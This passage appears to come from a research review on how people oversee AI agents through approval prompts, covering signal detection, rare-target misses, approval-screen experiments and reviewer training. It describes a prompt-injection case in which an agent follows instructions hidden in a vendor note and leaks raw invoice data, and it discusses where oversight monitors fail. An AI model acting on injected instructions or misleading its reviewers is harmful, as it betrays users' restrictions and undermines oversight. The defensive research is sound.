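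Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both come from the false alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of bad actions that the reviewer refuses (100% minus the miss rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

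c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who can't tell bad requests from harmless ones refuses both equally often, so d′ is 0. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means they lean towards refusing.

The clerk in the earlier invoice example refused 7 of 10 bad payments and 19 of 190 good ones. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, the clerk's d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.38. At that d′, cutting the miss rate from 30% to 10% would raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. Lowering one rate without raising the other requires a higher d′, which comes from better information or more skill in using it.

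The best criterion depends on how common bad actions are and on what each kind of error costs. If *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *M* the cost of approving a bad one and *F* the cost of refusing a harmless one, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*p* × *M*)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The clerk sees 19 good payments for every bad one. If a bad payment costs 19 times as much as a delayed good one, the fraction equals 1 and the best criterion is 0. The clerk should then refuse about 18% of the good payments to catch 82% of the bad ones. If both errors cost the same, the best criterion is 1.63, and the clerk should let through about three-quarters of the bad payments. The clerk's actual criterion is right if a bad payment costs roughly ten times as much as a delay.

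Some leniency is therefore sensible when bad actions are rare, but it becomes a mistake if the reviewer doesn't consider how much damage each one could do.

### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely present. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

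People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because their criterion shifts, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by only 0.13, which could be chance. The true criterion shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

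Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect.

Feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets. When people learned after every trial whether they had been right, rarity made them more reluctant to report a target than it did when they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nearly all of the feedback confirms that no target was present. Without feedback, the added reluctance disappeared in some experiments. In tasks where people sort items into categories, the effect could reverse, so that people began counting milder cases as members of the rare category.

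People who review agents seldom get formal feedback on each decision, but after almost every approval they see nothing go wrong, which may have a similar effect. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved after seeing their results, but many of them had just learned they had missed something.

A particular kind of bad action can be much rarer than bad actions as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The researcher Stephen Mitroff compares this with mammography, where any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, a clerk who sees a few duplicate invoices every month might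 see a forged change of bank details once in several years.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Detection increased only when they added bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback, and this also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift, so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed.

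Almost all of this research used pictures, and most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had a target on 2% to 5% of trials. Reading commands or payment details is a different task, often with much rarer targets. The direction of the effect probably carries over to approval requests, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

### Fading attention

Even a reviewer with a sensible criterion can stop paying attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying the problem for the Royal Air Force, had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within the first half hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

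*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in vigilance experiments is fleeting, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Approval requests also remain open until the reviewer answers. Mackworth's findings therefore apply most directly to people who watch an agent live, who may be looking elsewhere while a transfer finishes.

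Reviewers can give a request too little attention even when it waits for them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

This is hard to distinguish from a shift in the criterion. Suppose the clerk approves half of the payment requests without reading them. The hit rate falls from 70% to 35% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 1.02, so the clerk appears to have become less perceptive and much more lenient, although they judge the requests they do read exactly as before. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands in long sessions, could have become more lenient or could have been approving some commands without reading them.

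The remedy depends on why a clerk approves bad payments. Reminding a lenient clerk how expensive a bad payment is may help, but a clerk who has stopped reading probably needs a break or fewer requests.

Sensors offer little help so far. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the tasks in which they fixed a silent defect from those in which they didn't, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. Time spent not typing was a better sign, at 62% when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking. If so, software that measures engagement by counting clicks and keystrokes could misclassify careful reviewers as idle.

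### Trust in an agent that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. MDDI describes it as over-trusting an automated system that has performed reliably. A reliable agent rarely takes bad actions, so automation bias and the low-prevalence effect usually occur together. A reviewer affected by low prevalence may still search for bad actions but demand stronger evidence, while one who trusts the agent may not search at all.

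The concern is older than language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment similarly described their own programming skills as "getting rusty".

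Another interviewee checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Several had stayed busy without thinking about the content, for example by approving commands or repeatedly telling the agent to fix something, so a record of frequent interaction is poor evidence of review.

Some interviewees had decided that a low-stakes task wasn't worth checking, which is a reasonable choice rather than a bias if an error would be easy to fix. One interviewee called not checking a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been checking, so they can't have weighed the risk.

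Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had checked properly. In the experiment, participants' average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 after they saw their first results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because some people rated themselves highly without checking more than anyone else. An organisation that wants reviewers to assess their own work might do better to ask how thoroughly they checked than how confident they are.

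### Evidence that isn't on the screen

Even an attentive and suspicious reviewer will miss a bad action if the request leaves out what makes it bad. The fraudulent travel refund looked identical to a genuine one, so the two could not be told apart (d′ was 0).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

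The command "python3 setup.py", like "npm run analyze" in the browser game, looks routine but runs code that the prompt doesn't show. To judge it, a reviewer has to open the file or see a reliable account of what the script will change.

Sometimes the missing evidence lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example involving invoices:

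1. A user wants suppliers' invoices reconciled and tells the agent that the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The action breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file at step 3. A reviewer who sees only step 4 has no good reason to refuse it.

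### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice trials, each person judged 12 requests, six harmless and six bad, in workflows of up to 12 steps involving email, documents and purchasing.

The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them differently. It showed the user's restriction verbatim, the exact pending action, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and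 that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, and the reviewer could open the supporting log entries.

The last two columns follow from the pooled counts.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
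| Instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Linked statement of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With each richer screen, people became better at telling bad requests from harmless ones (a higher d′) and readier to refuse (a shift in criterion). The greater readiness to refuse accounts for more of the drop in bad approvals. If people with the short description had kept their d′ of 1.26 but adopted the criterion of the group with linked consequences, they would have approved about 33% of the bad requests instead of 55%. With that group's higher d′ but their own criterion, they would have approved about 45%. These estimates are rough because they pool people with different abilities and assume the simplest version of signal detection theory.

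People were right to refuse more readily in this experiment. Half of the requests were bad, so if both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion was 0, and even the group with linked consequences was slightly too lenient. People may also have learned how often something was wrong from reading the user's restriction and the earlier steps.

The advantage of the linked statement over the full log is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced approvals of bad requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The larger difference is between the short description and the log, so the first priority should be to show reviewers the evidence.

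The linked statement did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or step-by-step account could work better.

The statements in the experiment were correct, but in real use software would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and tracks which files came from which data. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It flagged 69 of 80 violations that could be recognised only from earlier steps, and 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. If the monitor overlooks a connection, the reviewer may see a summary that reports no problem with a bad action.

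### One bad action in 1,000

In ordinary work, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are bad. If one in 1,000 were bad, and reviewers with the best screen performed as they did in the experiment, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests in every 1,000 and catch the bad one about 76% of the time. That is roughly 187 needless refusals for each bad action caught.

In every 10,000 requests, reviewers using the short description would make about 83 needless refusals and catch 0.45 bad actions. With the best screen, they would stop about three more bad actions but make almost 600 more needless refusals. At the median review times, 1,000 decisions would take 9.2 hours with the linked statement, compared with 4.5 hours with the short description.

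Reviewers would probably not keep refusing 14% of harmless requests for long. Their colleagues would complain, and the research on rare targets suggests their criterion would rise. This table shows what would happen if they became more lenient but kept a d′ of 1.77.

| Harmless requests refused | Needless refusals per 1,000 requests | Chance of catching the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 142 | 76% |
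| 3% | 30 | 46% |
| 1% | 10 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9% |

The best row depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad action than to refuse a harmless one. If it is 1,000 times worse, reviewers should refuse about 19% of harmless requests, which is even more than in the top row. If it is 100 times worse, they should refuse only about 1.4% and accept missing two-thirds of the bad actions. A low catch rate can therefore be the best result available from a given screen, though it would be too low to rely on for protecting the company's main bank account.

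The estimates may also be too optimistic, because they depend on d′ staying the same when bad actions are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that it did for visual search, but d′ would fall if reviewers stopped reading some of the requests. To catch 90% of bad actions while refusing 1% of harmless ones, reviewers would need a d′ of 3.6, about twice what they achieved with the best screen. A better screen alone is unlikely to close that gap if reviewers still have to find one bad action among 1,000.

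### Faster review and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in wrong decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the answers of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

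In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

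The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the cases in which the agent's answer was wrong when they saw a flowchart of its steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the displays came with different tasks. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked "reasonable". An agent can follow sensible steps and still make a mistake in one of them, such as copying the wrong price.

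For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose because people using the new display no longer rejected right answers.

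When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the size of this increase is very uncertain, and the time saved could also be due to chance. Still, a reviewer who feels surer of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague or look again.

The design may have encouraged this. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own trace recorded as met, even when the trace was wrong. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand. Participants could look things up in the browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

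Hossain and colleagues found no such problem with their linked statement. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did with the full log. One possible reason is that their screen stated an effect for the reviewer to judge, while the green ticks already gave part of the verdict. Another is that their screen drew on a record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's account of them. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle which feature mattered, and Hossain and colleagues call for a test in which some summaries are deliberately wrong.

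### What to put on the screen

Singapore's framework advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and to avoid long logs or raw data that reviewers may struggle to decipher. People do have trouble with long records. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies repeatedly complained about the amount of text, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers found the full log much more demanding than the short description. Those volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and might have stopped reading the logs if they had had to review a hundred in a day.

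But the shortest screen in that experiment had the highest miss rate by a wide margin, and the full log, though tedious, cut approvals of bad requests by 22.5 percentage points. A rule to keep requests short would do harm if it led a designer to drop the user's restriction or the history of an attachment. A better rule is to put the decisive facts first and keep the supporting record one click away. The linked statement took reviewers less time than the log and kept all the facts.

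IMDA also suggests including the action's risk or a confidence score. *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more cautious about confidence. An agent's confidence can help a person decide whether a recommended answer is correct, but it is less useful for reviewing a risky action, because the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it thought was wrong. An agent that has accepted an injected instruction may be entirely confident.

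For risky actions, AWS recommends signals from outside the agent, such as a check against company policy, a warning that the input looks manipulated, or a comparison with similar past decisions. Each signal needs a plain-language explanation that the reviewer can check, such as "This supplier's account number has changed since the last payment", because a reviewer can't do much with a score like "risk 0.72".

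Plain explanations help with commands too, provided that the exact command stays visible. In IMDA's case study, Tencent's CodeBuddy explains what a database backup command does, where the copy goes and that the original database won't change. Few people without technical training could work this out from the command. But the explanation omits who can read the backup folder, which a reviewer would need to know if the database contained customers' details. It also calls the backup a "read-only operation", which is true of the database but might reassure a reviewer who should be asking about the copy.

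Approval must apply to the recorded action and its exact arguments, because the agent's description may be wrong and the action may change after the reviewer has read it.

For the invoice agent that finds a mismatched bank account, a request along these lines would fit on a phone screen:

> You asked the agent to pay this month's approved invoices. If you approve, it will send €1,840 to the account ending 4417. This account number comes from the emailed invoice. The vendor record lists an account ending 0932, which received the last 11 payments. There is no record that anyone has confirmed the change with the supplier.

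Software can fill in each line from the user's instruction, the pending tool call, the trace and the vendor record, and link it to its source. The request doesn't include a verdict or the agent's opinion of its own work. The last line matters because reviewers easily overlook a check that never took place. If the request had only read "Allow send_payment?", the clerk would have had to think of the missing phone call unprompted. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing clearly where evidence is missing, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

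## Whether training improves detection

Organisations also train their reviewers, because a better approval screen helps only those who look at it and understand it. After training, people often say they will be more careful, or do better on a quiz, but neither result shows that they would refuse more bad actions. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people to supervise AI agents and then measured what they caught. The best available evidence comes from studies that did only part of this, and from research on automated control systems, airport security and phishing.

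### Evidence from people who use agents

Li and colleagues asked participants in HAT-Lab, their simulated workplace, whether the experience would make them more cautious with agents. In the two groups shown the stronger warnings, over 90% of those who had noticed an attack said it would. Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can fall for attacks safely and learn from them.

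The 90% figure is weak evidence about detection. It excludes the participants who noticed nothing, who were the majority and need training most. The researchers did not retest participants to see whether the more cautious ones caught more attacks. They also saved the full explanation of the attacks for a debriefing after the study, so participants probably answered the question before they received that explanation.

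In HAT-Lab, participants who had, or thought they might have had, a bad experience with AI in the past noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for the rest, so both groups missed more than 90%. The bad experiences may have taught people to look for problems, but sceptical people may also be more likely to remember an AI's mistakes.

A pilot study presented at the 2026 DEF CON security conference would measure detection directly. *Stop Pressing 1*, by Sabri, describes high-school computer science classes in which students review an agent's actions. The study compares plain confirmation with having students predict what an action will do and with having the agent write questions for them to check. Sabri plants bad actions among the requests, such as a changed parameter, a swapped software package or a summary that omits a side effect. She counts how many the students catch and how many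 harmless requests they flag.

The published abstract reports no results, so it doesn't show whether predicting helps. The pilot also tests a way of approving actions more than a course of training, but a student who predicts what a command will do and then sees what it did learns a little each time. When the agent writes the questions, a compromised agent could use them to lead the student away from the problem. Sabri also tests this risk.

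Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, tested training in a randomised trial, but measured its effect with a quiz. Of 151 people, about half took a three-minute lesson on AI risks, which advised them to think for themselves first and verify important information elsewhere. The others took an equally short lesson on passwords, backups and software updates. On 18 questions immediately afterwards, the AI-risk group scored 65.3% and the others 57.4%.

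The lesson helped less with recognising threats, the skill that matters most for reviewers. Scores on those questions were 62.0% with the lesson and 57.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped more with checking whether information was genuine, where the scores were 54.4% and 43.4%. But choosing the right check in a quiz is much easier than remembering to make it during a long run of approvals.

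Knowing about the danger may not change behaviour. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents.

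The survey provides no evidence that awareness of incidents alone makes developers more careful when approving actions, though hearing about incidents is unlikely to make them careless. Developers who take more risks may instead come across more incidents, and those who follow security news may report their own shortcuts more honestly.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent had changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or let the agent read passwords without a close look. These are also self-reports, and careful people may both inspect diffs and scrutinise requests. But inspecting a diff is a specific task, so it is easier to teach than vigilance.

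### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Psychologists have compared warning people that an automated system can fail with letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students supervised a simulated life support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

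The researchers told every student that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the tenth fault until the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

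This is a very large effect, although each group had only about a dozen people. It had disappeared by the next missed alarm, three faults later, when 22% and 18% of the two groups overlooked the fault. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the second had learned in training.

If someone reviewing an agent learned that way, a payment could be stolen, and the reviewer might never discover the mistake. The simulated fault soon pushed the spacecraft's readings out of range, but a payment to a forged account can go unnoticed until the real supplier complains.

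At the last fault, the alarm sounded but the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The share was about the same whether or not they had experienced silent failures in training. Those who had experienced them checked the system more often while no alarm was sounding (19 times a minute, compared with 14), but were no more thorough in checking the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor more closely when the aid was silent.

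An approval request resembles the wrong diagnosis more than the silent alarm, since in both cases a system proposes an action and a person decides whether to go ahead. A silent alarm is more like an automated reviewer that lets a bad action through without asking anyone. The 80% and 18% figures therefore apply mainly to people who monitor an agent behind an automated reviewer. For approvals, the experiments suggest that practice with wrong proposals makes people check proposals more. The extra checking should help, because the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't.

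More checking isn't always enough to detect bad advice. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened all the readings needed to tell that the advice was wrong.

If the pattern holds for agents, practice has to cover each kind of failure separately. A clerk who has practised only on emails with injected instructions may be no better at noticing that the agent never made a check it reported. The students were also tested on the same day they were trained, and the aid failed in three of the 14 test faults. In a job where a bad request might turn up once a year, reviewers would meet failures far less often and longer after training.

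### Learning what harmless looks like

Airport screeners have to find threats that vary and are hard to predict, so a trainer can't show them every example. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes an alternative. In four experiments, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items that passengers may carry, and then searched simulated bags. The training made them better at telling bags with threats from bags without, not just readier to raise the alarm.

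An accounts clerk could learn from ordinary payments in a similar way. A clerk who knows what each supplier usually charges, when its invoices arrive and which bank it uses might spot an unusual request without having seen that fraud before. Developers could likewise learn which files and servers a routine command accesses.

Training on harmless examples should work less well against imitation. In baggage screening, a threat may be hidden among safe items, but it doesn't usually imitate them. An attacker can make a fraudulent invoice look exactly like last month's, or give a harmful script an ordinary name. Familiarity might then even reassure the reviewer. The training would therefore also have to cover what the action does, such as where the money goes.

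Extensive professional training doesn't eliminate misses either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are at the upper end of the published rates and some targets are very hard to see. Some misses also happen because people don't look at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and knowing what a threat looks like doesn't help with objects a screener never looks at.

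In Wolfe and colleagues' research, bursts of frequent targets helped people detect more targets, but false alarms rose too. The bursts probably did more to make people willing to answer "yes" than to improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets. A trainer who counts only the bad actions that reviewers catch could mistake this willingness for an improvement in skill.

### Phishing training in large organisations

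Studies of phishing training are much larger. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link. In the best-controlled study, a California hospital system randomly assigned its employees to five groups for eight months. Four groups saw different training pages after clicking, while the fifth saw only an error message. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

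The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the untrained group's. Click rates varied far more from one email to another. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy, and the trained groups clicked on that email about as often as the untrained group. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

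After adjusting for differences between emails, Ho and colleagues estimate that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%. If training cut the odds of the clerk in the invoice example missing a bad payment by the same proportion, the miss rate would fall from 30% to about 28%.

One reason for the small effect is that few people took the training. Employees closed the training page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the page, and completed only 24% of sessions. For employees who had completed an interactive lesson, in which they answered questions about an example email, the odds of later clicking were 19% lower than for those who had seen such a lesson without finishing it.

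The 19% could reflect the kind of people who finish a lesson rather than the effect of the lesson itself. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because people who completed the static pages showed no such benefit. But completing a static page took only a click at the bottom, while the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so the people who finished it may have been more conscientious.

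The hospital also required every employee to take a broader security course each year. People who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had done so many months before. This comparison can't rule out a permanent benefit, since nearly everyone had taken the course at some point. However, earlier studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that gains from security training fade, within a month in one study and within four or five months in others.

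In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that those who received training pages clicked on phishing emails more often than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training produced a small improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The training therefore probably made people warier without teaching them much about how to tell a bad email from a good one.

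Training pages can even make people more likely to click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns at an American university, with 192,840 fake emails sent to 19,341 staff. Of the people who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page itself raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

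One suggested explanation for the added risk is that people may grow bolder after a mistake that has no consequences. But the university showed the training page to everyone who clicked, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. The added risk largely disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how such emails play on emotions and mental shortcuts. It grew slightly when the page marked up the warning signs in the email.

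How far the phishing results apply to agents is debatable. Training should work better for designated approvers, because their job is to judge requests and their employer can make them finish a course before they start, whereas phishing emails reach people who are busy with something else. But Li and colleagues point out that a phishing email comes from a stranger, and people know to distrust strangers. An approval request comes from an assistant that the user has put to work, and the user is mostly wondering whether the job is done. The phishing results may therefore understate what a serious course could achieve for professional approvers and overstate what it could achieve for ordinary users who click through their own agent's prompts.

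### What training can mend

A lesson can only help if the reviewer lacked something that the lesson supplies. The same bad approval can have several causes.

| Why the reviewer approved | Example | What training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know what the action would do | A user doesn't realise that a named script can run any code | A good deal, if the reviewer learns a specific check |
| Could have seen the problem but didn't look | A player ignores the script's contents in the history above the prompt | Something, if practice makes looking a habit |
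| Had stopped reading after many requests | A tester clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time | Very little |
| Had no evidence to go on | A request to send "report.csv" doesn't reveal what is in the file | Only whether the reviewer asks for more |
| Saw the evidence and still went along | A student opens every reading and follows the wrong diagnosis | Unclear |

The first cause, not understanding the request, is real. Salerno and colleagues cite research on security warnings and phone permissions, which suggests that people often don't understand the requests they see on screen. A reviewer who doesn't know that force-pushing overwrites a branch's history can learn this in a minute, and can then judge a request that previously meant nothing to them.

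More training wouldn't address fatigue, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within an afternoon. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell during long sessions, and a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop unless the slower and faster testers knew different things. Giving reviewers fewer prompts might help.

The testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on, which fatigue doesn't explain. Ignorance isn't an obvious explanation either, since they were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous. Perhaps they weren't looking for danger because nothing had given them a reason to. Realistic practice is most likely to help with this problem, since it could let reviewers experience missing a dangerous command before they start work.

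Training can teach reviewers to notice when evidence is missing and to respond, though it can't supply the evidence. Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that telling staff to "be careful" with AI repeats a mistake companies made with suspicious links. He would teach them when to escalate, for instance whenever a tool recommends bypassing a normal process. His advice comes from experience rather than an experiment, but it fits Hydari and colleagues' finding that a page worked better when it gave people something to do. Escalating more often also means that somebody has to answer more questions.

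### The argument over training

Some evidence suggests that training may do little to improve detection. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation bias affects both novices and experts, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Practice alone also doesn't stop people from neglecting to monitor a reliable system. Radiologists and baggage screeners train for far longer than any clerk will, and they still miss rare targets. In large randomised trials, the most common form of security training has produced either no gain or a gain of a point or two.

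Agent review may be harder still, because a reviewer might go years without seeing a bad request, and the benefits of security training seem to last for months at most. Training that doesn't work can also do harm if it leads managers to conclude that they can safely give the agent more access.

However, most of this evidence comes from telling people things, often on a page they closed without reading. In Bahner and colleagues' study, all the students had been told that the aid could fail, and both groups had the same amount of practice. Of those who practised with an aid that never failed, 80% missed its first silent failure. Practising with an aid that failed, and getting feedback, helped. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers also improved after seeing the results of their work, without any lesson.

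An approver also has a narrower task than someone reading email. A phishing email can be about anything, but a clerk who approves payments can practise comparing the account number with the vendor record until it becomes routine. That habit might plausibly survive even if the clerk's general vigilance lapses, but none of these experiments tested a habit over months.

Practice probably improves detection in the hours after training, which is when researchers have measured its benefits. The evidence that it still helps months later is much weaker. The alertness that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after a visible failure may have faded within a single correct task. Reviewers who have just practised on a run of bad actions may also refuse too many good ones, and the experiments that found the largest gains didn't measure this.

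A trial could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could give some approvers a lecture and others several hours of practice with realistic failures and feedback. Six months later, they could plant a few harmless copies of bad actions among thousands of ordinary requests, and count how many each group catches and how many ordinary requests it needlessly refuses. Without such a trial, an organisation can reasonably expect practice to improve the specific checks its reviewers have rehearsed recently, but should expect very little from a yearly reminder to be careful.

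## Building and testing a training programme for reviewers

Practice seems to improve the particular checks people rehearse, so a programme should start from the decisions its reviewers make. Sorting a month of approval requests by type will identify most of these decisions. For the invoice agent, the types might include payments to a known account, payments to a changed one, new vendor records and emails to suppliers. Beside each type, the designer can note the harm a wrong approval would do and the evidence that would expose the problem. If the approval request doesn't show that evidence, the organisation should add it to the screen before training anyone.

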